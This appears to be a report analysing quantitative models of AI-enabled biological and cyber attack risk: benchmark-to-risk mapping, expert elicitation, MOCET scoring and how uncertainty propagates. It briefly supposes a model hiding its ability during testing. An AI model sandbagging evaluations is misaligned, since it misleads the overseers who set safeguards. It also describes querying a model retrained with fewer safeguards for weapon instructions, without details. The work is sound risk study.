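2. Build a risk model for each scenario from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the stage probabilities and the harm per success.
3. Estimate the baseline from past incidents and have an expert review it.
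4. Choose an indicator for each factor, usually the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the work involved.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had AI of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

SaferAI tested the baseline review by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. A reviewer of a biological baseline would have far less data to check the figures against.

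A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the factor, widely accepted by researchers and not yet saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly every task, so it can no longer measure differences between strong models.

SaferAI ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each, the experts imagine an AI system that reliably solves that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate the factor for attackers with full access to this system, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers.

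Each draw of the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose a cautious expert gives each of two stages a 10% probability of success, and a worried expert gives each 50%. Multiplying the stages gives overall estimates of 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Averaging the experts at each stage before multiplying would give 30% × 30%, or 9%, because it doesn't account for the same expert being worried about both stages.

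### From a score to a stage probability

In SaferAI's Bayesian network, the benchmark score is a node with an arrow to every factor that depends on it. Each stage's table then has one row for each level of AI ability. An invented network with two stages might look like this:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Chance of passing stage one | Chance of passing stage two | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
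| None (baseline) | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Hard | 90% | 30% | 27% |

If a company's model solves the medium task but not the hard one, the estimate is 10.5%. If its next model solves the hard task, the estimate rises to 27% without anyone consulting the experts again.

The network can also represent doubt about the test score. Suppose an AI model solves only the medium task, but testers see a 20% chance that it could solve the hard one and failed because it hid its ability or was tested badly. The estimate becomes 0.8 × 10.5% + 0.2 × 27%, or 13.8%. SaferAI's current risk models assume that test scores are accurate. Murray and colleagues expect that if a large set of risk models included this doubt, it would influence the results more than any other input, because one misleading score lowers the estimates for many stages at once.

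The network can also introduce error because it links each stage only to the previous one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI asks experts to estimate each stage given the AI's score and success at the previous stage. This is exact if nobody can pass a stage without having passed all the earlier ones, but SaferAI does not require its stages to follow the order of the attack. Suppose the hundred groups in the earlier example, half of which pass each stage 80% of the time and half 20%, face ten stages that they can attempt in any order. The true chance of passing all ten is 5.4%. Multiplying the first stage's 50% by nine factors of 68%, the pass rate given success at one other stage, gives only 1.6%. SaferAI limits this error by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario, which reduces the variation in skill. The error would be larger in a biological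 model that covered everyone with a science degree, because their skills vary more.

Estimating the inputs for even one model takes a lot of work. For SaferAI's scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts each gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts.

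In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. The two decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which can lower the mean even if the middle estimate rises. For example, replacing three equally likely values of 1, 2 and 12 with 2, 3 and 4 raises the middle value from 2 to 3 but lowers the mean from 5 to 3. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

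### How far the experts disagree

An earlier SaferAI study shows how much the estimates depend on experts' reading of a benchmark. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single stage, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. The baseline probability was 25%. The experts worked in two separate groups and looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The table shows the final estimates of the five experts who answered for every task.

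| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5.5 hours | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI system able to solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that tidy puzzles don't include. Using group A's figure for the hardest task instead of group B's would nearly double the result of a full risk model.

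The members of each group had talked to each other, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently. One expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time a harder task appeared.

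This disagreement now applies to existing AI systems. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, and they rejected the benchmark as saturated. SaferAI prefers benchmarks to uplift trials partly because benchmarks stay useful for longer, but Cybench stayed useful for little more than a year after the workshop.

In the ransomware scenario, simulated experts' stage probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A biological model would still need human experts, especially to estimate the numbers of attackers and deaths, where there is the least evidence.

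### Six stages of a biological attack

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum standard for when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The leading companies already describe their lower biological threshold similarly, roughly as significantly helping people with limited expertise or resources to make a known weapon, but they have no shared way to measure that help. The paper therefore follows SaferAI's steps and divides an attack into six stages.

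| Stage | Main barrier | Tests of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Saturated question sets |
| Acquisition | Materials and screening | One company's tests, with unpublished methods |
| Modification | Hands-on skill | Several tests, with scores still rising |
| Formulation | Hands-on skill | Partly covered by one company's troubleshooting test |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | No dedicated test |
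| Avoiding controls | Institutional | No dedicated test |

Acquisition and delivery are the two stages that an attacker can pass by more than one route.

This list could distort an estimate in two ways. Screening appears both as a barrier to acquisition and under avoiding controls, so an expert who allowed for it in both places would count the same obstacle twice. The list also includes a stage for modifying the agent, which is unnecessary in the scenario that best matches the companies' lower threshold, where a novice uses a known agent. If an analyst gave that stage a 20% chance of success and multiplied it in anyway, the result would be five times too low. SaferAI's own rules are to leave out unnecessary stages and avoid counting a failure twice.

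Anterola and colleagues find that the gains from AI are uneven. The gains are large at the planning stage, where the tests can measure little further improvement. The main evidence for modification is a test of practical virology on which experts score about 22%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 30%, and its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52%. The measured gains over the whole chain are small and erratic, since the ratios from Anthropic's protocol trials rose and then slipped.

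None of these scores is a stage probability, any more than the plan scores from the uplift trials were.

### The missing test

In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues could use a test in which an AI system has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026. In April GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and in later tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The paper proposes that a company add safeguards once a model's completion rate is clearly above zero.

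No biological test plays this role, because every existing one is saturated, not accepted across the field, or doesn't cover the full chain. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but they cover only laboratory work and outsiders cannot repeat them. RAND's trial had a proper comparison group but rated whole plans instead of stages. There are also no published expert estimates of AI's effect on each stage of a biological attack that use an explicit baseline and are accepted by several companies. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to estimate the chance of success, and they also give no values for the number of attacks or the deaths per attack.

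This is the right decision, but since nobody can ethically test the whole chain, the missing estimates will have to come partly from experts.

The paper does describe how a decision rule would work if those estimates existed. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers into the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it. A company would have to act if the 90th percentile of that ratio exceeded a level set in advance, such as 2, and the gains were concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery.

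Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious. The company has to act if experts think AI most likely multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 but see a 15% chance that the factor is above 2. It does not have to act if they are confident that the factor is between 1.4 and 1.8. Disagreement among experts would therefore tend to trigger safeguards, which is reasonable if a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

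The condition about where the gains occur is harder to defend, because it makes a difference only when better planning or modification doubles the overall chance, and then it prevents the rule from working. Anterola and colleagues include it so that planning improvements that leave the overall chance unchanged cannot trigger the rule, but such improvements could not double the ratio for the whole chain anyway. The condition might still be useful if experts tend to read too much into high scores on written tests, but correcting their estimates directly would work better.

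A ratio also leaves out much of the expected harm that the paper sets out to measure. The ratio is the same whether AI raises the chance of success from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 10% to 20%, and it does not change if AI triples the number of people who try.

### Why the weakest stage offers only temporary protection

The paper's main reassurance is the weakest-stage argument introduced earlier, that large gains in information help attackers little as long as physical work and hands-on skill still stop most of them. Anterola and colleagues call this a "monitored, time-limited assumption".

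This protection could stop holding. If attackers already pass the planning stage 90% of the time, further improvement there can raise the overall chance of success by at most a factor of 1.1. If they pass formulation 5% of the time, improvement there could raise it up to twentyfold. So when a chain has one very hard stage, the risk is low today but could grow a lot. The protection is weaker still if attackers can substitute one route for another.

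The paper cites several signs that the physical barriers are weakening. One AI system plans gene-editing experiments for non-specialists. In another project, AI agents helped design 92 antibody-like proteins that researchers then tested in the laboratory. A third system uses smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory workers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and dispute that hands-on skill is still the barrier most analysts assume it to be. They want benchmarks that test the key tasks an attacker would have to complete. Such benchmarks would fit a decomposition model better than general biology questions do.

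None of this work demonstrates a complete attack, and most of it shows what AI can do for people who already have a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides more direct evidence about novices and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models in completing the core tasks. The assumption therefore looks sound for novices using those models, but it is less secure for trained people and needs fresh evidence for newer models. Anterola and colleagues recommend watching for a sustained rise in the estimates for acquisition, formulation and delivery, but they have no test of delivery, so they could not detect a rise in that estimate.

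### MOCET: scoring the instructions themselves

In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) asked a small, freely available language model for weapon-making instructions, using a version that another developer had retrained to have fewer safeguards. They split the answers into steps and estimated the chance that each step would work, without using expert panels or human trials.

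A nearest-neighbour model estimates the probability for each step. It turns the step's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then finds the 20 most similar items in a reference collection with known outcomes. If 17 of the 20 were right, the step would get a probability of 85%. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the chance that the instructions work, and multiplying that by the average casualties in past events gives the MOCET score, in casualties per attempt. For a yearly figure, Kim and Potluri assume 30 attempts, the number of mass murders they take from FBI data for 2017.

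They report results for one chemical and one biological weapon. Two annotators with PhD-level training also rated the instructions.

| Weapon | Calculated chance of success | Annotators' rating | Casualties per past event | Casualties per attempt | Casualties per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0.82% | 0.5% | 2,315 | 18.94 | 568 |
| Biological | 1.18% | 16.5% | 49.6 | 0.58 | 17.5 |

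The simulation adds little here, since 0.82% × 2,315 gives 19 directly.

Kim and Potluri tested the scoring on general academic and technical benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour model gave significantly higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. This shows that the scores contain some information, but not that they are accurate probabilities. With enough questions, even average scores of 62% for right answers and 58% for wrong ones would differ significantly. Exam questions also don't show whether someone could carry out a step in a laboratory.

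Small errors in the scores can compound into a large error when an analyst multiplies them. If instructions have 20 steps that each work 90% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 12%. If the model scores each step at 80%, the result is 1.2%. Kim and Potluri argue that the method is robust because deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the result by only about 1%. Their derivation covers only deviations that average out to zero, with some steps too high and others too low. Even then, 20 steps that are each off by 10% change the result by about 10%. If all 20 are 10% too high, the result is 6.7 times the correct value.

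The annotators' ratings suggest that errors of this size do occur. They put the biological weapon's chance of success at 14 times the calculated value, which would raise its score from 0.58 to about 8 casualties per attempt. Kim and Potluri treat the comparison as indirect support for the method, but it covers only two weapons and shows a large disagreement on one of them, so it is stronger evidence against the method than for it.

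The method also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that the attacker carries out correct instructions perfectly, and that the attacker never checks a fact or asks a follow-up question. Assuming perfect execution makes the score too high, while assuming no checking or follow-up questions makes it too low, because real people can notice and correct mistakes. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

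Kim and Potluri accept that the score is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but they consider it reliable for comparing safeguards because, they say, it always moves in the same direction as the threat. This is not guaranteed. For example, instructions with 10 steps at 90% each score 35%, while a more detailed version with 20 steps at 93% each scores 23%, even though every step is more reliable and the extra detail might help a novice.

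The casualty weights affect the ranking more than the AI does. The chemical weapon's instructions were less likely to work, but its score is 33 times higher because past events involving it caused far more casualties. The casualty average comes from only five events and includes injuries as well as deaths. If only deaths are counted, the average falls from 2,315 to 375 and the score from 19 to about 3. Even 375 deaths per event must largely reflect attacks by states, since no terrorist group has killed hundreds of people with a chemical weapon. It therefore makes little sense to apply that average to a novice following a chatbot's instructions.

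For the biological weapon, the historical average may instead be too low, because a handful of small past events cannot show how bad a rare large attack might be. Multiplying some averages by the chance of success may also count failures twice. A third weapon in the same data averaged 0.55 casualties per event over more than 20 events, so many of those events probably harmed nobody, and the average already includes them.

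The figure of 30 attempts a year is the least plausible input. It assumes that every mass murderer in the United States would choose the weapon in question. Righetti's model has only about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide to make a dangerous virus.

### What each final number means

The three methods would answer different questions even if their inputs were perfect.

| Method | Final number | Compared with a baseline? | How it treats the number of attempts |
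|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Expected yearly harm when attackers have AI with a given test score | Yes | Experts estimate it, and AI can change it |
| Anterola and colleagues | None yet; the planned rule uses a ratio of chances of success | Yes | Left out of the ratio |
| MOCET | Deaths and injuries expected per attempt | No | Fixed at 30 for the yearly version |

If AI doubled the number of people who attempt an attack without making any of them more likely to succeed, SaferAI's estimate would double, but the planned ratio and the MOCET score would stay the same.

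MOCET's lack of a baseline also undermines its main conclusion. Kim and Potluri infer from the non-zero scores that freely available models can meaningfully lower the barriers to an attack. But a product of positive probabilities is always above zero, and someone with a search engine might have had the same chance of success. Kim and Potluri also did not publish a score for the original model with its safeguards, so the results cannot show how much danger the retraining added.

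Companies and regulators need SaferAI's number most, because they can compare it with the cost of a safeguard and it has the same structure as Righetti's estimate. It is also the hardest to produce for biology. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to work on this, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads the group, with SaferAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as partners and GovAI among the subcontractors. Over three years from February 2026, the consortium is to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to test AI models against them.

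Anterola and colleagues described the consortium's work as still under way in July 2026, and no risk model from it appears to be public yet. SecureBio helped create the virology test on which GPT-5.5 scored 52%. Its *2025 in Review* describes the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question and a key focus of its work in 2026.

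## How uncertainty grows when the factors are multiplied

Each factor in a bioattack estimate is uncertain, and multiplying independent factors gives a result more uncertain than any of them. Righetti puts a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000 around a baseline of about 2,000 deaths a year, which is more believable than the two-decimal precision of Kim and Potluri's MOCET scores.

### Adding variances on a log scale

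Modellers often describe a factor that could be wrong by ten times or more with a log-normal distribution, a skewed distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. If σ is the standard deviation of a factor's natural logarithm, then:

**σ² of the product = sum of the factors' σ²**

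An expert usually gives a 90% interval instead of σ. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, or 3.29 apart, so:

**σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

Two factors that each span a tenfold interval each have a σ of 0.70. Their product has a σ of 0.99, which corresponds to a 26-fold interval. This is narrower than 100-fold because both factors are unlikely to be near the same extreme at once.

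The table applies the rule to the biology PhDs in Righetti's baseline.

| Factor | 90% interval | High ÷ low | σ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40,000–400,000 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Radicalization rate, per million per year | 0.03–3 | 100 | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Escalation | 10–40% | 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
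| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Deaths per year | 18–32,000 | about 1,750 | 2.27 | 5.15 |

(The σ² column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Multiplying the low ends of the six ranges together, and then the high ends, would give a range from 0.24 deaths a year to 2.4 million, a ten-million-fold difference. That is far too wide for a 90% interval, because reaching either end would require six separate errors in the same direction.

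### Why Righetti's interval is narrower

Righetti's interval for all three groups spans a factor of 240 rather than 1,750. The choice of distributions explains little of the gap. Righetti's appendix lists log-normal distributions for the number of people and for deaths, and beta distributions, fitted to be roughly log-normal, for the factors that are probabilities. A beta distribution cannot exceed 100%, whereas a log-normal distribution with the PhDs' interval for operational success would exceed it in 5% of draws. But the interval for that factor is too narrow for this difference to matter much. For the yearly chance of an attack by a PhD, the rule gives a 300-fold interval, the same width as Righetti's reported interval of 0.02% to 6%.

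Adding the three groups causes most of the narrowing. Righetti's combined interval for attacks by the three groups is 0.1% to 8%, an 80-fold range. The top of the range barely moves, because one dangerous group is enough to make the total high. The bottom rises fivefold, because the total is very low only if all three groups' rates are very low.

This assumes the errors for the three groups are independent, and they probably are not. Righetti judged all three radicalization rates largely from the same historical comparisons, so if one is ten times too high, the others may be too. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 0.03% to 10%, and adding the groups would not narrow it.

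Combining the 80-fold interval with those for escalation and deaths gives an interval of about 670-fold, still well above the 240-fold range from 146 to 35,000. The results for both the baseline and the AI coaching scenario are close to what the rule would give if deaths per epidemic spanned a factor of about 30 instead of the stated 100. The distributions in the appendix do not account for this discrepancy. If the stated range for deaths is right, 146 to 35,000 is too narrow.

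Murray and colleagues also use beta distributions for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use PERT distributions, which have a fixed minimum and maximum. They warn that their method probably underestimates the total when very large losses are possible, as discussed in the next section.

### Medians reported as expected deaths

The mean of a log-normal distribution is always above its median:

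**Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

The mean is only 1.3 times the median for a tenfold interval and 2.7 times for a 100-fold one, but it is 13 times the median for the yearly deaths attributed to the PhDs. That median is about 760 deaths a year, and the mean is about 10,000. Roughly 87% of the simulated values would fall below the mean.

Multiplying the central values in Righetti's table gives a third estimate for the same group, about 2,900 deaths a year. It differs from both the median and the mean because the central values are a mixture of medians and means. An analyst could present any of the three as the best estimate, but an official given only that number would not know that, on these inputs, there is a 45% chance that the true figure exceeds 1,000 deaths a year and a 19% chance that it is below 100.

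A reader can often work out whether a report's central estimate is a median or a mean. The median of a log-normal distribution is the square root of the product of the range's low and high ends. For 146 and 35,000 this is about 2,300, which fits the earlier point that Righetti's 2,000 is a median. If the results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about four times as high, or 8,000. The same correction raises deaths in the coaching scenario from 14,000 a year to nearly 58,000, so AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. The earlier figure of 24,000 falls between those two because it used a mean for deaths per epidemic and Righetti's central values for everything else.

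### Stages that the same people pass

The calculations so far assume that the factors are independent. Stage probabilities rarely are, and the error from assuming independence grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose 10% of people pass each of five stages with a probability of 0.8, and the other 90% pass each with a probability of 0.02. The average pass rate at each stage is 9.8%. Multiplying the five averages gives 0.000009, or nine successes per million people. The true rate is about 0.033 (0.1 × 0.8⁵, plus a negligible amount from the other 90%), which is more than 3,000 times as high.

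As with the skilled and unskilled groups earlier, the remedy is to estimate the pass rate at each stage given success at the earlier ones. The pass rates are then 9.8% at the first stage, 66% at the second and about 80% from the third on. An expert who has just estimated 10% for the first stage may find 80% hard to believe for a later stage that is no easier, and may estimate too low.

The opposite error is to assume the attacker is skilled. That gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is ten times too high because only one person in ten is skilled. Multiplying averages can also overestimate success when people who are good at one stage tend to be bad at another. If half of a population passes the first stage 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the other half does the reverse, multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true rate is 16%.

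If an analyst puts a range around each population average and draws from the ranges independently, the resulting distribution will be centred on the wrong number, however many draws the analyst makes. The 2006 event tree used 500 draws and Righetti used 100,000. Righetti leaves out a formal correlation to keep the model simple. Murray and colleagues can add a shared cause to their Bayesian network. They also mention copulas, functions that link variables without changing each one's distribution, but decided against using them in their cybersecurity models.

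An analyst's errors can also be correlated across factors. If people who are more likely to succeed are also more willing to try, as Righetti suggests, an analyst who underestimates laboratory success may also underestimate the radicalization rate. When two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the product gains the term 2ρσ₁σ₂. A correlation of 0.5 between these two factors would widen the PhDs' interval from 1,750-fold to about 3,500-fold. The median would stay at 760 deaths a year, but the mean would rise from 10,000 to about 16,000.

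Negative correlations narrow the interval. For example, if viruses that are easier to make are also less likely to spread, a correlation of −0.5 between laboratory success and escalation would narrow it to about 1,400-fold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although they expect more attempts when success is more likely.

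### Combining experts who disagree

The two usual methods of combining several experts' distributions treat extreme opinions very differently. One takes the median of the experts' values at each percentile. The other averages the distributions, which in a simulation means picking an expert at random for each draw. In the example below, three invented experts estimate deaths per year, each with a log-normal distribution.

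| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 270 |
| Expert B | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| Expert C | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 270,000 |
| Median of percentiles | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| Average of distributions | 23 | 1,150 | 430,000 | 90,000 |

The two methods nearly agree on the median, but their means differ by a factor of more than 30. Taking medians reproduces expert B's figures. If expert C's figures were all ten times higher, the fourth row would not change, but the mean in the last row would rise to about 890,000.

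Righetti combined the reviewers' answers by taking medians of percentiles, so the combined intervals mostly reflect how unsure a typical reviewer was and do not show how far the reviewers disagreed. Even so, the combined interval for baseline deaths runs from 58 to 237,000 a year, a range of about 4,000-fold and far wider than Righetti's own. As the rule predicts, the reviewers' intervals widen as more factors enter the result, from 12-fold for the number of capable people to 100-fold for the chance of an epidemic. Murray and colleagues average distributions instead of taking medians, so disagreement carries through to their result.

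Taking the median protects an estimate against careless answers, which matters when some survey respondents misread a question, as Righetti suspected. But it can also discard the answer of the one expert who knows something the others do not. To estimate expected deaths, it is better to average the experts' distributions, provided the analyst first asks the experts with extreme answers to explain them.

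### One formula, two answers on laboratory accidents

A dispute over laboratory accidents shows how far apart two careful estimates can be even when both sides multiply the same factors. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make certain respiratory viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a short calculation for influenza:

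- US high-containment laboratories recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year.
- An infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting a worldwide outbreak, which makes the chance of a pandemic about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
- The pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

They concluded that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. The high estimate is 700 times the low one because they multiplied all the low values together and all the high values together. If each of their ranges were an independent 90% interval, the rule for log-normal factors would give a 90% interval for the product that spans a factor of about 120. They give the toll of a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs put the low end at about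 17 million. The 2 million looks like a slip for 20 million, which fits their final result.

Fouchier (2015), who ran experiments of this kind at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, challenged these inputs in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. US laboratories had reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010, so he calculated a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years. He then divided by 10 for the Dutch laboratory's extra safety measures, by 100 for the effect of vaccines and drugs on onward spread, and by another 100 for quarantine.

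Lipsitch and Inglesby had also used records from a US government institute, which implied about one infection per 100 worker-years. Fouchier's rate of one per 700,000 is 7,000 times lower. Multiplying this difference by the two factors of 100 gives a difference of about 70 million times between the estimates of the chance of a pandemic. Neither estimate includes how many people would die.

In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and saw no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker about five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also objected that many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the recorded infection rate to account for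 those protections counts them twice.

Protections can fail together, so their effects can't always be multiplied. Quarantine and giving vaccines or drugs after an accident both help only if someone notices the infection in time. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two protections cut the overall risk only about tenfold, even if they cut it 10,000-fold in the other nine cases, because both fail in the same case. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of high containment believing it was safe, so the people exposed were outside the protected laboratory.

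A record of no infections also does not show that the rate is zero. The reply uses a standard statistical rule under which zero events in n years is compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 3/n. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the true yearly rate could be as high as 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% in the first calculation.

Fouchier also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets might spread less easily and be less deadly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that this should lower the estimate somewhat. If only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to people, for example, the risk would be a quarter as large. Fouchier defended the low infection rate again in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), after a challenge from Lynn Klotz.

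Lipsitch and Inglesby have the better argument about the large reductions, although the top of their range assumes that a new strain would spread like pandemic influenza and still kill 60% of those infected. Fouchier's estimate is far outside their range. An interval built from one side's inputs reflects that side's uncertainty but not the chance that the other side is right. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism also reached very different conclusions from similar models.

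### Whether such wide ranges are any use

An official might reasonably find a range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year too wide to act on. It is much wider than the factor of three to ten that the National Research Council considered common in mature risk assessments. The intervals for Righetti's baseline and coaching scenario also overlap between 1,200 and 35,000 deaths, so the model might seem unable to show whether AI makes a difference.

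Righetti replies that some of this uncertainty cannot be reduced, that governments and companies will have to decide anyway, and that a simple model at least shows which assumptions they are relying on. This reply is correct, since an expert who gives a single figure without a model knows no more about radicalization rates. But it does not explain how to act on such a range.

Many of the unknowns are the same with and without AI, so they cancel when an analyst divides the risk with AI by the risk without it. If AI raises graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% and changes nothing else, the risk from graduates rises elevenfold, whatever the true radicalization rate or number of deaths per epidemic. The overlap between the two intervals is therefore no reason to doubt that the risk rises. The number of added deaths remains very uncertain, however, because it is found by subtraction, which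 does not cancel the unknowns.

Some decisions are also the same across the whole range. Righetti values the harm that AI adds in the coaching scenario at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. A safeguard that removed half of it would be worth $5 billion to $500 billion a year. If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying even at the low end. At $50 billion, it would be worth buying at the high end but not at the low end, so the official would need either the mean or better evidence to decide.

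## Why rare, very large outbreaks dominate expected deaths

To estimate mean deaths, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give outbreaks far larger than any attack has caused. In Righetti's model, deaths per epidemic is one of the two most uncertain factors, and its mean can change severalfold depending on how the analyst treats less than 1% of outbreaks.

### Two ways to estimate deaths per attack

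For agents that do not spread from person to person, analysts usually simulate casualties by estimating how many people an attack would expose, how many of them would fall ill and how many of the sick would die despite treatment. If an attack exposes 20,000 people, 30% of them fall ill and 40% of the sick die, the death toll is 2,400. Any of these estimates could be wrong, but the death toll cannot exceed the number of people exposed.

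A contagious disease has no such limit, because each case can cause others. If every infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each infects two, it leads to 1,024. A small error in the rate of spread therefore becomes a very large error in the death toll. The dispute over the 2006 event tree showed how few of the necessary inputs anyone has measured. Righetti avoids simulation and instead takes the range of deaths from past epidemics.

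### The Pareto distribution and its mean

Researchers often describe the sizes of epidemics with a Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If m is the smallest outbreak that counts, then:

**Chance that an outbreak kills more than x people = (m/x)^α**

The tail exponent, α, sets how quickly outbreaks become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less.

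With an exponent of 0.7, for example, outbreaks ten times as large are one-fifth as common, so those killing 100,000 to a million people contribute twice as many expected deaths as those killing 10,000 to 100,000. Each higher tenfold band doubles the contribution again, so the total grows without limit. With an exponent of 1.4, outbreaks ten times as large are only 1/25 as common. Each band contributes 40% as much as the one below it, so the total is finite.

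No outbreak can kill more people than there are, so the analyst needs a cap, H. If every outbreak that would exceed the cap counts as one that just reaches it, the mean is:

**Mean = m × [1 + ((H/m)^(1−α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α)]**

The table uses a minimum of 10,000 deaths, which is Righetti's definition of an epidemic.

| Tail exponent | Cap on deaths | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Share of expected deaths from the worst 1% of outbreaks |
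|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 million | 27,000 | 241,000 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1 billion | 27,000 | 1,030,000 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 10 million | 16,000 | 33,000 | 23% |
| 1.4 | 1 billion | 16,000 | 35,000 | 26% |

With an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap on outbreak size from 10 million to 1 billion more than quadruples the mean, although fewer than 1% of outbreaks are large enough to be affected. With an exponent of 1.4, the same change hardly raises the mean.

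A heavy tail also makes Monte Carlo results unreliable. In the second row, one outbreak in 3,200 reaches the cap, but these outbreaks account for 31% of the mean. A simulation with 500 draws, the number Battelle used for each agent in 2006, would have an 85% chance of including none of them.

### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They fitted their distribution only to epidemics before the end of 1945, because they wanted outbreaks that had run their course without vaccines or effective treatments. Of the 395 epidemics in that period, 182 had a known death toll. The tail followed a power law with an exponent of 0.71, and changing each epidemic's recorded intensity at random by up to 50% made little difference.

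This exponent describes intensity, which Marani and colleagues define as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. It does not describe total deaths, since a three-year epidemic kills three times as many people as a one-year epidemic of the same intensity. Righetti doubled the yearly figures to account for duration.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses a corrected version of the same work to estimate how much the world should spend on vaccine factories. The correction left the tail almost unchanged but lowered the estimated frequency of pandemics. In the corrected version, a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 is expected about every 105 years, compared with every 59 years in the original.

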